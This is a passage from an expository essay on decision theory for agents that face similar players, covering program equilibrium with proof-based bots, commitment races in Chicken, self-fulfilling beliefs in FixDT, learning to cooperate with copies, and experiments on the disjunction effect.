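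CDT is compatible with this kind of cooperation because the text Alice submits is an input to Bob's program, so her choice of text causes his program's move. DiGiovanni therefore argues that the players do not need LDT to cooperate. A CDT agent who can only cooperate or defect unconditionally will defect, but one who can submit a program may submit CliqueBot.

Submitting CliqueBot also takes much less confidence in the other player than ordinary cooperation does. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will submit CliqueBot with probability r and DefectBot otherwise. Her expected payoff is 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, if she submits CliqueBot and 1 if she submits DefectBot. CliqueBot is therefore better for any r above 0, whereas an EDT agent choosing an unconditional act in the standard game needed a dependence above one half to cooperate. CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so Alice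 never risks getting 0. However, a pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, so each player still needs some reason to think the other might submit CliqueBot.

The players must also submit exactly the same text. Two CliqueBots that encode their source code differently will defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. Alice could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to choose them in advance. Her program can't simply simulate Bob's either, because the simulations would never end if his also simulated hers.

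Barasz and colleagues solve this problem with programs that look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement S, if the axioms prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", they also prove S.

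Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of S, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. This implication can itself be proved from the axioms and FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The result still holds if the two programs are written in different programming languages, or if they check only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

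FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from the same paper, defects against unconditional cooperators. Before cooperating, it also requires a second proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

Players who can read each other's code cannot always predict each other. In *ampeh*, a game that girls play in Ghana, two players clap and jump, and each lands on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots that play this game and can read each other's programs. If each could predict the other in time, one would ensure a match and the other would prevent it, which is impossible. So at least one of them must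 fail to predict the other. The programs in the prisoner's dilemma avoid this problem because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both are satisfied when the two proofs succeed.

### Refusing to learn the other player's demand

DiGiovanni distinguishes problems like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players agree on an outcome they would like to reach together, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. Chicken is a bargaining problem. In Aumann's version, each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2.

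Suppose Bob can commit to daring, and Alice will find out before she moves. She will then yield, because 2 is better than 0, and Bob will get 7. But if she cannot find out, his commitment does not influence her. She may therefore be better off if she arranges beforehand not to learn what he has done, and lets him know this. That changes her belief-forming procedure, E. She might destroy the channel that would carry his message, or alter E so that it ignores the message. Her action-selecting procedure, D, can stay the same, but the beliefs it receives will no longer depend on whether Bob has committed.

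Bob can do the same, and each also has an incentive to commit first. DiGiovanni and others call this a *commitment race*. If both players refuse to learn anything about the other's commitment, they are playing the ordinary simultaneous game. Let y be Alice's probability that Bob will yield, and assume that she thinks his choice is independent of hers. Then

V(dare) = 7y

V(yield) = 6y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + 4y

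so she dares if y is above 2/3. If she puts y at 0.8, daring is worth 5.6 to her and yielding 5.2. If Bob has the same opinion of her, both dare and both get 0. Nobody has made a mistake in calculating. Each expected the other to yield, and each had deliberately avoided the evidence that would have corrected this.

The players can collide even when their beliefs are accurate. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each correctly believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, but they still both dare in one game out of nine.

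Updatelessness helps with part of the problem. An updateless agent can safely learn that Bob has committed to daring, because she will still do what she would have committed to without knowing this. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares remarks that someone could almost certainly get a less consistent agent to pay to avoid information, and Carlsmith sees avoiding this as one of the main attractions of updatelessness. According to DiGiovanni, updatelessness can also prevent ill-considered commitments, as when an agent commits to a large demand because she never thought of a fair compromise.

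But the incentive to dare remains. An updateless Alice still chooses her policy using her earlier probabilities. If those put y at 0.8, the best policy is to dare no matter what she later learns about Bob. An updateless Bob with similar probabilities adopts the same policy. DiGiovanni adds that the two may not start from the same priors. It may also be hard for an agent to convince others that she is updateless, because in most other situations agents do better by using what they learn.

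The players would avoid the collision if they were linked strongly enough. Suppose Alice follows EDT and assigns probability e to Bob doing exactly as she does. If she is certain that he will otherwise yield, yielding is worth 6 to her and daring is worth 7(1 − e), so she yields if e is above 1/7. This threshold is much lower than in the standard game, so a modest resemblance might be enough. But if daring alone were worth 60 instead of 7, e would have to exceed 0.9. DiGiovanni expects bargainers' procedures to differ, and this matters most when getting one's way is worth much more than compromising.

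People often propose that everyone should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. This works for Alice if the other bargainers do the same, or if they choose their best response to whatever she commits to. DiGiovanni asks why she should expect them to respond that way. She does not choose her own policy as a response to theirs, because she does not want them to exploit her, and they may reason the same way. Readers suggested that Alice might know from Bob's source code, or from experience with other agents, that he will reject a large demand. She would then have a good reason to make a moderate one, but Bob could use the same kind of knowledge about her to justify a large demand.

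Yudkowsky has proposed a softer procedure. Each player first proposes the outcome they consider fair. If the other refuses, they offer a series of alternatives that are worse for both players but reduce the proposer's payoff more. The payoffs, with the proposer's listed first, might go from (100, 100) to (98, 99) and then to (96, 98). Players with slightly different ideas of fairness should eventually reach an agreement, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea. DiGiovanni agrees that this works once both players have accepted the procedure, but doubts that both always will. A player who expects the other to back down anyway may worry that accepting the procedure would remove the danger of a damaging fight and so encourage the other to demand more. The other could promise not to demand more, but would then have to prove how it would have behaved if the first player had opted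 out.

### Choosing as if the other player had foreseen it

The idea of choosing by plans or policies is older than these theories. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 that agents should choose an overall policy instead of choosing each act separately. Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, the related view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it would later look better.

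McClennen did not think, however, that a player in a simultaneous game should choose as if the other player would foresee and respond to whatever she chose. He called that rule ridiculous and used it to attack an assumption of standard game theory, which Gibbard, in a reply, named the *Mutual Predictability Assumption*. Under this assumption, a rational player is convinced throughout her reasoning that her opponent will already have foreseen whatever she finally concludes. McClennen argued that anyone who accepts the assumption must also accept the rule.

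The rule works badly in Chicken, where it leads both players to dare and crash. If Alice imagines that Bob will foresee her choice and make his best reply, she expects 7 from daring, because he will yield, and 2 from yielding, because he will dare. So she dares, and Bob does too, by the same reasoning.

Gibbard agreed that the rule is foolish but denied that it follows from the assumption. He distinguished two sentences:

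- If I am going to dare, then he expects me to dare.
- If I were to dare, he would expect me to dare.

Alice can accept the first sentence. She is confident that she will do whatever is rational and that Bob has worked out what that is, so if she learns that she is going to dare, she will conclude that he expects it. But she need not accept the second sentence. If yielding is the rational choice, Bob expects her to yield, and he would be wrong if she were to dare.

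Gibbard compared this to a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the right total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so he can accept that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But wanting more money would be a foolish reason to mark $130, since the total is $125 whatever he marks.

An FDT agent would also mark $125, since the sum does not depend on what her decision function returns. FDT's supporters and Gibbard disagree about whether an opponent's expectation is also independent of what it returns. Gibbard's opponent works out what the correct theory of rationality recommends, and his expectation would stay the same if Alice departed from that recommendation. If Bob predicts Alice by running her own D, FDT's supporters will say that his expectation would have been different had D returned something else, while causal decision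 theorists, including Gibbard, will say that it would not.

Readable source code removes this disagreement. If Bob reads Alice's program before he chooses, she moves first, so causal decision theorists can also accept that he would have expected her to dare if she had submitted a program that dares. The players crash if each submits a program that dares, assuming they are moving first, and neither waits to read the other's.

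### Loyalty to an earlier self

A recent forum post suggests that FDT and UDT should not compete with CDT and EDT, because they belong to a subject separate from decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. It calls this subject commitment theory, which studies how an agent should bind her future self. The post invites readers to commit to doing, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who keeps this commitment will pay Parfit's driver on reaching the city, perhaps out of a kind of loyalty to her earlier self, even if she sees that paying then gains her nothing.

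The post tests this on a variant of a case that William MacAskill devised against FDT. An agent sees two transparent boxes and must take one. Taking the right box will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her painfully if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right box. If he had predicted that she would take the left box, he would have put nothing in it. FDT recommends taking the left box, and many philosophers regard this as absurd.

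Before the prediction, the agent can commit to the right box and accept hours of cleaning, or commit to the left box and accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of a terrible death. Many people accept larger risks to avoid smaller chores. The post concludes that the agent might understandably have committed to the left box, and that keeping that commitment now would be tragic but intelligible. This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it gives an agent who never made the commitment no reason to take the bomb.

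The post acknowledges that a commitment made today does not cover predictions based on the agent's earlier self, which is Soares's objection to Son-of-CDT. It regards this as unimportant for people, because hardly anyone has ever been able to predict them in such detail. That is plausible, but the same reasoning does not apply to an agent with an exact copy made before the commitment.

Suppose Alice and Bob are already copies of each other when both make the general commitment on the same afternoon. If Alice uses causal reasoning to work out what it would have been good to commit to that afternoon, she holds Bob's commitment fixed and defects. If she asks what the original agent should have committed to before the copying, she cooperates, and so does Bob. The commitment does not specify how far back she should go. The post also leaves open how to reason about players who are similar but not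 identical, which it treats as part of the older dispute between CDT and EDT.

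## When an agent's beliefs include beliefs about its own choice

An agent who plays against someone similar has to form beliefs about what she herself will do. In the formula act = D(E(x), u), beliefs come first and the choice comes afterwards. But an EDT agent needs p, the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does, and by the usual definition

p = P(both cooperate) / P(Alice cooperates).

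E must therefore assign a probability to Alice's cooperating before D has selected an action. This is circular, because Alice's action depends on D, D's output depends on b, and b now includes a probability for what D will return.

### Predicting one's own act

Some decision theorists avoid the loop by keeping acts out of the agent's probabilities. As Schwarz explains in *Objects of Choice* (2020), Leonard Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, so his agent needs probabilities only for the states. This works if Alice can find states that don't depend on what she does. If she takes the states to be "Bob cooperates" and "Bob defects", defecting is better in both. If she instead takes them to be "Bob does what I do", with probability m, and "Bob does the opposite", cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, so she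 cooperates if m is above 3/4. Both descriptions cover the same four cells of the table. Savage's method therefore doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because Alice has to take a side when she picks the states.

Richard Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions, any of which can have a probability. The probabilities can then represent a dependence between two choices. The drawback is that Alice must also assign probabilities to her own acts.

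Let y be Alice's probability that she will cooperate, and let Bob be her exact twin. Both cooperate with probability y and both defect with probability 1 − y. If y is strictly between 0 and 1, p is y/y = 1 and q is 0/(1 − y) = 0, so she cooperates. But if E has already determined that D will return "defect", y is 0 and p is 0/0. The value EDT assigns to cooperating is then undefined, so she can't compare it with defecting.

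Near-certainty causes a different problem. Suppose the twins always reach the same decision, but each has a small chance of slipping and doing the opposite, and never when the other does. Here are Alice's probabilities when she is undecided and when she is nearly sure that she will defect:

| | Undecided | Nearly sure she will defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 49.4% | 0.4% |
| **Only Alice cooperates** | 0.6% | 0.6% |
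| **Only Bob cooperates** | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| **Both defect** | 49.4% | 98.4% |
| **Δ** | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When she is undecided, cooperating is strong evidence that Bob will cooperate. When she is nearly sure she will defect, any cooperation would probably be a mistake, which is not evidence that Bob will cooperate. An EDT agent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so expecting to defect leads her to defect.

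Schwarz describes a case with the same structure. You will get a reward for closing your eyes by accident and a punishment for closing them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open. After that, if you close them, it will most likely be by accident, so closing them seems to have a high expected value under both EDT and CDT. But you can't choose to close them by accident, so the proposition "I close my eyes" doesn't describe what you would be choosing.

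Jeffrey suggests judging an act on the supposition that one has finally decided on it. This would remove the slips from Alice's calculation, but it wouldn't help if she were certain that she wouldn't decide to cooperate. Schwarz proposes representing the agent's options with a special set of propositions that describe neither the acts nor the decisions. Alice would still have to know how likely Bob is to cooperate given each of these propositions.

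### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have probabilities for acts she is still choosing between, a view he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Wolfgang Spohn had made a similar claim in 1977. James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Arif Ahmed reject it. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the two sides mostly disagree about words.

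Liu and Price start from Frank Ramsey's account of probability, on which a person's degree of belief is a disposition to accept bets. Someone who will pay up to 5 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains gives rain a probability of one half. Now offer Alice a ticket, priced at 5, that pays 10 if she cooperates in the standard game. If she buys it and cooperates, she ends up with at least 5, and without it she can get no more than 3. She will therefore buy it even if, a moment ago, she thought she was very unlikely to cooperate, so her purchase is evidence of what she wants but not of what she expected to do. Liu and Price conclude that Ramsey's model cannot give an agent probabilities for her present acts, though it can give her probabilities for what she will do next week.

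The same argument applies to an agent's beliefs about the other player if that player is her exact twin. Suppose the ticket pays 10 if her twin, Bob, cooperates. An EDT agent can buy it, cooperate, and be certain of winning, so we can't infer from her purchase how likely she previously thought Bob was to cooperate. A CDT agent thinks she can't affect whether the ticket wins, so the price she will pay still measures her belief. If probabilities get their meaning from betting, an EDT agent who is still deliberating has no probability for her twin's act, just as she has none for her own.

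Alice can still have p and q. Ramsey thought that someone can have a degree of belief in one proposition given another without any definite degree of belief in the second, and several later philosophers have also treated conditional probability as basic. Alice can then be sure that Bob will match her while having no opinion about y. E supplies p and q, D compares the acts, and Alice forms a belief about her own act only once she has decided. This removes the loop, and an EDT agent cooperates with her twin. Levi's view also rules out the models of deliberation in which the correlation fades as the agent grows more certain of her choice, because on his view she has no such certainty until she has chosen.

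Joyce thinks agents must be able to predict their own acts. He agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, and he keeps the probability of an act out of the calculation of its value. But he thinks we need such probabilities to explain how agents decide. On his account, Alice's confidence that she will decide to cooperate rises as cooperating looks better to her, and she has decided when she becomes certain. This would be wishful thinking if the belief were about the weather, but holding a belief about one's own decision helps to make it true, so the agent acquires evidence for the belief by adopting it. The philosopher David Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*.

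If Alice follows EDT and deliberates in this way against an exact twin, cooperating looks better at every value of y strictly between 0 and 1, so y rises to 1. With the slips in the table, y moves toward about 98.8% if it starts above about 1.2%. As in Skyrms's model, she stops short of certainty, because defecting would look better if y rose any further. If y starts below about 1.2%, it falls, and she defects. So her choice depends on the starting value of y, which might come only from a record of how people like her usually behave.

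According to Joyce's *evidential autonomy thesis*, an agent who regards herself as free may, while deliberating, ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. Alice can set the record aside, start out undecided, and end up cooperating.

But the record is also evidence about Bob. If Alice raises y from 1% to 50% and remains confident that he will match her, she must raise her probability that he cooperates by about as much, though she has learned nothing new about him. An evidential decision theorist can say that her decision will be better evidence about Bob than any record. A causal decision theorist can answer that Alice's freedom covers only her own act, and she has no more right to ignore evidence about Bob than about a stranger. Joyce's thesis doesn't settle which of them is right.

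Huw Price, who has defended EDT, made the stronger claim in 1993 that an agent treats her free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Bob's act isn't an effect of Alice's, so this would make Δ equal to 0, and an EDT agent would defect against her own twin. Joyce calls such claims basically right, but his own thesis, as he states it, concerns only evidence about what the agent will do, so it doesn't change p or q.

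Liu and Price think little separates Joyce from Ramsey and Levi. Joyce counts an intention that is being formed as a kind of belief, and Ramsey doesn't. Both accept that agents have a special way of learning what they are about to do. The philosopher Richard Moran calls the underlying phenomenon *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather, not your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you consider what would be best. Your answer rests on your reasons for acting, so it can't be one of those reasons.

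They add that one can easily build a system that does predict its own acts. Their example is a person whose phone assistant forecasts his choices from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the person and the phone as one agent, that agent assigns probabilities to its present acts based on ordinary evidence. Whether an artificial player can predict itself while choosing therefore depends partly on how it is designed.

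### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

If an agent's beliefs about her own acts can be self-fulfilling, she may have several sets of beliefs available, each of which would be correct if she adopted it. Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and others have developed FixDT (fixed-point decision theory) around this idea.

A FixDT agent doesn't begin with a set of probabilities. She begins with a function f, which takes any probabilities she might settle on and returns the ones that would be justified if she did. If her opinions make no difference to the subject, f returns the same answer for every input and amounts to an ordinary prior. She must then meet two requirements:

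- Her probabilities must be a *fixed point* of f, meaning that f returns them unchanged.
- Among the fixed points, she must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose Alice is a robot whose controller acts on her own value of y. It makes three random draws, each of which comes out "cooperate" with probability y, and does whatever most of the draws say. If she settles on y, the probability that she will actually cooperate is

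f(y) = y³ + 3y²(1 − y) = 3y² − 2y³.

The fixed points, where f(y) = y, are 0, 1/2 and 1. Those at 0 and 1 are stable. If she starts at 0.6 and keeps replacing her belief with the one it justifies, she moves to 0.65, then 0.72, and on toward 1. From 0.4 she moves to 0.35, then 0.28, and on toward 0. The fixed point at 1/2 is unstable because starting slightly above or below it leads her away from it.

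Suppose Bob is an exact copy of Alice whose controller makes the same draws, so they always choose the same action. In the standard game, a fixed point y is then worth 2y + (1 − y) = 1 + y. The three fixed points are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, so Alice settles on y = 1 and cooperates. Settling on the belief that she will cooperate makes her cooperate, so she forms her belief and chooses her action in a single selection, which does the work of both E and D.

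FixDT requires f to be continuous, so that a small change in the input never makes the output jump. Without this, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the controller cooperates if y is below 1/2 and otherwise defects. Then f(y) is 1 when y is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no belief y matches the probability it leads to. A continuous f always has a fixed point. Its graph starts at or above the line f(y) = y when y is 0 and ends at or below it when y is 1, so it must meet the line somewhere. (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same for many propositions at once.) A controller that switches very steeply but continuously near 1/2 has a fixed point near 1/2. Demski suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on how well an agent can know herself.

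FixDT doesn't specify how f should treat Bob's act. In the example, f makes his act vary with Alice's belief. If she took f to describe only what her belief causes, Bob's probability of cooperating would be some fixed c, and she would defect for the usual causal reason. Bob would defect too, so c = 0 would be accurate. Under FixDT, the dispute about how twins should act therefore becomes a dispute about how to define f.

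Experience may not correct a mistaken f. Suppose Alice also gives some weight to a false hypothesis, g(y) = y/2, according to which she always cooperates half as often as she expects to. Her overall function is a weighted average of f and g. If g has more than one fifth of the weight, the fixed points at 1/2 and 1 vanish and only y = 0 remains, so she settles on it and defects. But f and g agree at y = 0, so nothing she observes there counts against g, and she never finds out that she could have cooperated.

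A reader thought this was no worse than an ordinary gap in knowledge. Nobody worries, for example, that we haven't tested whether doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes would bring about utopia. Demski partly accepted the comparison but replied that exploring is harder for a FixDT agent. The agent can only try out beliefs it already considers fixed points, so exploring can't confirm one it has ruled out.

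Unstable fixed points are even harder to learn. Suppose a news network's forecasts of bank runs cause bank runs, so that the number of runs is always 5% higher than the forecast. A forecast of zero would be accurate, so zero is a fixed point. But forecasters who start at 100 will see 105 runs, raise their forecast, and move further from zero with each correction.

### Beliefs about oneself that bear on others

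Demski knew of no account of how agents could learn to cooperate, either through self-fulfilling beliefs or through the correlations that EDT relies on. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give one for EDT in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, but it requires strong assumptions.

They study agents that act repeatedly, observe the results and update by Bayes' rule. An agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each act after any history, so it covers E, D and the agent's goals together. Her *environment*, ν, is everything that responds to her, including the other players. She doesn't know either in advance, and has a prior w over pairs of them. Her beliefs are *decoupled* if the prior factors:

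w(π, ν) = w(π)w(ν).

Her own acts then teach her about her policy and nothing about anyone else's. Otherwise, her beliefs are *coupled*.

For example, suppose Alice thinks that each player has one of two policies, always cooperating or always defecting, and that the two are equally likely. If her beliefs are decoupled, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25, and p and q are both 0.5. Now suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob has a copy of her policy and a 40% chance that he has an independent one:

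| | Bob always cooperates | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice always cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Alice always defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Then p is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, q is 0.2, and Δ is 0.6. An EDT agent cooperates, although neither policy responds to the other.

Meulemans and colleagues define the degree of *functional similarity* between a policy and an environment as

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π)w(ν))].

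This is 0 for every pair if the prior factors. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.68 bits for each matching pair in the table and −1.32 bits for each mismatched pair. The average, weighted by the prior, is about 0.28 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between π and ν, which measures how much you learn about one by learning the other.

The name is a little misleading. If Alice were certain that Bob's policy was the opposite of hers, the average would be 1 bit, the same as for a perfect copy, but Δ would be −1 and she would have a strong reason to defect. The paper acknowledges in a note that a prior can couple policies that are functionally dissimilar. S also depends on the agent's prior, so two people can disagree about how similar the same two programs are. It measures how strongly Alice connects her policy with Bob's, not whether she is right to connect them.

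The agents follow EDT, conditioning on their own acts when they predict what happens next. A CDT agent would update her beliefs on what she observed but not on what she did. Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT because it opens new routes to cooperation and because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. They left out FDT because they considered it too hard to formalize for a sequence of choices. To keep every conditional probability defined, they assume a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent never assigns a probability of exactly 0 to any possible history or any act after it.

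### How copies can come to cooperate

In the paper's main example, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the standard payoffs. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. They don't know that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having an identical policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from a long list.

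Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would defect in each of the first k rounds against someone who also defected. After k rounds of mutual defection, Bayes' rule gives

Δ = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

Suppose α is 0.2. Before the first round, m₀ is 1 and Δ is 0.2, so both players defect. If half the policies on the list would have done the same, Δ rises to 0.33, and both players defect again. If 30% of the policies would have defected twice, Δ rises to 0.45, and both players defect a third time. If 24% would have defected three times, Δ rises to 0.51, and both players cooperate from the fourth round on.

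The players come to trust each other because they defected at the same time. Each time their moves match, they gain evidence that they are copies, and this evidence is stronger when fewer other policies would have produced the same match. If a quarter or more of the policies on the list would defect forever, Δ never exceeds one half and the players never cooperate, even though they are still copies.

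Meulemans and colleagues' general result concerns what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is the best one by EDT's standard, given that player's own beliefs, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. They prove that their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if everyone sees all the moves, the grain of uncertainty holds, and each agent's prior includes a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive weight to what is actually the case, including the players' actual policies. If the beliefs are decoupled, the agents approach a Nash equilibrium instead, a result the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993, and they defect.

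In the limit, the original difficulty returns, because players who always cooperate become certain that they will, which leaves q undefined. The paper treats this certainty as the limit of a sequence of less certain beliefs. Suppose Alice gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. Then q is 0 for every ε above 0, so she expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If she instead gives the ε to the outcome in which she alone defects, q is 1 for every ε above 0, so she expects 3 from defecting, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both sequences end with Alice certain that both players will cooperate, and she could not learn which to use by observing two cooperating players. EDT's defenders will use the first for an exact twin. The second gives the same answer as CDT, which holds Bob's act fixed.

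The *embedded equilibrium* is stricter than the subjective equilibrium. It requires the players to judge acts they never perform by a common standard, which describes how their policies may be related. Agents with identical priors approach an embedded equilibrium under the same conditions. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria depend on beliefs that no common standard could support.

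The results get much weaker when players see only part of what happens and have to learn their own payoffs. Any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change in her behavior would be disastrous, and so never make the change that would prove her wrong. Decoupled agents can also end up cooperating in this setting, by coming to believe that the environment copies whatever they do. Such an agent wrongly thinks that her cooperation causes Bob's, but she earns 2 each round and sees nothing that contradicts her belief.

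### Predicting a player who is predicting you

The grain of truth is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. In the coin game without the third player, Rowena wins if the coins match and Colin wins if they differ. Suppose that each considers only deterministic policies, and that each one's actual policy is on the other's list. Each would then learn to predict the other's next move almost perfectly. That is impossible, as it was for the two robots playing *ampeh*, so at least one of them must be following a policy that the other never considered.

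Adding the missing policy to Colin's list changes his beliefs, and may also change his best policy. That new best policy may be missing from Rowena's list, and adding it there could change her best policy in turn.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this kind of conflict between predicting and optimizing is widespread in repeated games. Roughly, if players can learn to predict a varied enough range of opposing strategies, their own best strategies may be ones that their opponents cannot learn to predict. The assumptions that each player predicts well and that each replies optimally can then be inconsistent with each other, even if each seems sensible alone.

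Meulemans and colleagues avoid the conflict in the example with the copies because the policy the players end up with, defecting for a while and then cooperating forever, is simple enough to be on the original list. For the general case, they need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who reason with that same set. This is again a fixed point, but of a set of hypotheses rather than a single belief.

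The 2025 paper builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can generate and more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is too complex to belong to any of those environments, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Earlier researchers solved this problem for decoupled agents with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that can themselves consult the device. The paper extends the solution to agents with coupled beliefs. It also introduces an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and proves that one exists.

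This answers Nachbar by changing what the players are able to consider, but it requires a reflective oracle, which no real agent can have. A program can approximate some reflective oracles with answers that eventually become correct, but it can't in general determine when they have. The guarantee also covers only that two such agents will come to predict each other accurately. Whether they cooperate still depends on their priors, as it earlier depended on α.

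Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a world with two copies of one agent takes about half as long to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a prior favoring simple worlds always makes the mutual information between policy and environment positive, but the amount may still be far too small for the standard game, where Δ has to exceed one half. There are also many more possible pairs of different agents than pairs of copies, so a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself determine how much total probability the copies get.

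## Experiments with people and trained models that face similar players

Researchers can observe whether someone cooperates, but not the beliefs or the rule that led her to do so. A person who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma may do so because she expects the other player to choose as she does and her rule counts this as a reason to cooperate. Or she may care what the other player gets. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can change what the participant knows about the other player and see whether she chooses differently.

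### People who know the other player's choice

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), had people play prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. Before choosing, players learned that their opponent had defected, learned that their opponent had cooperated, or learned nothing:

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
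| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

Many people defected in both of the first two conditions but cooperated in the third. Psychologists call this the *disjunction effect*. It violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would choose an act after learning that something had happened or that it hadn't, you should also choose it when you don't know whether it happened. If everyone had followed the principle, the cooperation rate in the third condition would have been between 3% and 16%.

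An EDT agent can produce the same pattern without changing her rule. Suppose Alice puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.2 in the standard game. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates. If she learns that Bob has cooperated, p and q both become 1, and she defects to get 3 instead of 2. If she learns that he has defected, both become 0, and she defects to get 1 instead of 0. The sure-thing principle fails for her because, until she learns Bob's choice, her own act is evidence about it.

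Shafir and Tversky argued instead that people who face uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility, and so don't notice that defecting is better whether the other player cooperates or defects. They also described *quasi-magical thinking*, in which a player acts as if cooperating could get the other player to cooperate. Someone who thinks this way makes the same choices as an EDT agent who expects the other player's choice to strongly match their own, so researchers cannot distinguish the two from cooperation rates alone.

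Other explanations also concern the rule people use to choose. Li and Taplin proposed that people who don't know the other player's choice pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the other player's. People might also estimate the value of each act from a few imagined outcomes, which could produce the effect even if they don't believe the choices are linked.

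Experimenters could test these accounts against the EDT one by measuring beliefs. *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson 1999) found evidence of the effect using players' own reports of what they expected, rather than beliefs the experimenter had controlled. But a player's expectation about the other player's choice is a single probability, and calculating Δ requires both what she expects if she herself cooperates and what she expects if she defects.

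### A replication and two related experiments

*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) reports a replication with 72 students in China. Each played 150 rounds against fictitious opponents, 50 in each of three conditions. The students cooperated in 19.9% of rounds when they believed the other player had defected, 30.1% when they believed the other had cooperated, and 35.9% when they had no information. The last figure is close to the 37% in the original 1992 study, but it exceeds the rate against known cooperators by only 6 percentage points, compared with 21 in the original. The researchers excluded 19 of 91 recruits for answering too quickly or too uniformly. Anyone who defected in every round would have shown no disjunction effect, so the exclusions may have made the average effect look larger.

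EDT probably doesn't explain most of this cooperation. The payoffs varied from round to round, but with the average differences between them, an EDT agent who cares only about her own payoff would cooperate if

30.21p > 17.79 + 31.58q.

She would therefore need a Δ of at least 0.59, which is a lot to expect with an anonymous stranger. Concern for others seems a more likely cause. More than a week before the game, the students had divided money between themselves and another person, and the more generous ones later cooperated more in all three conditions. But a fixed concern for others can't by itself explain why students cooperated most in the condition where they had the least information.

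The researchers also used response times to fit a model in which a player starts with some leaning and then accumulates noisy evidence until she reaches a decision. The students' starting point leaned further toward cooperation when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew the other had defected, but no further than when they knew the other had cooperated. During deliberation, the push toward defection was weaker when they didn't know the other's choice than when they knew it, whichever choice it was. Players would show this weaker push if they failed to think through each possibility, but also if they treated their own act as evidence of the other's.

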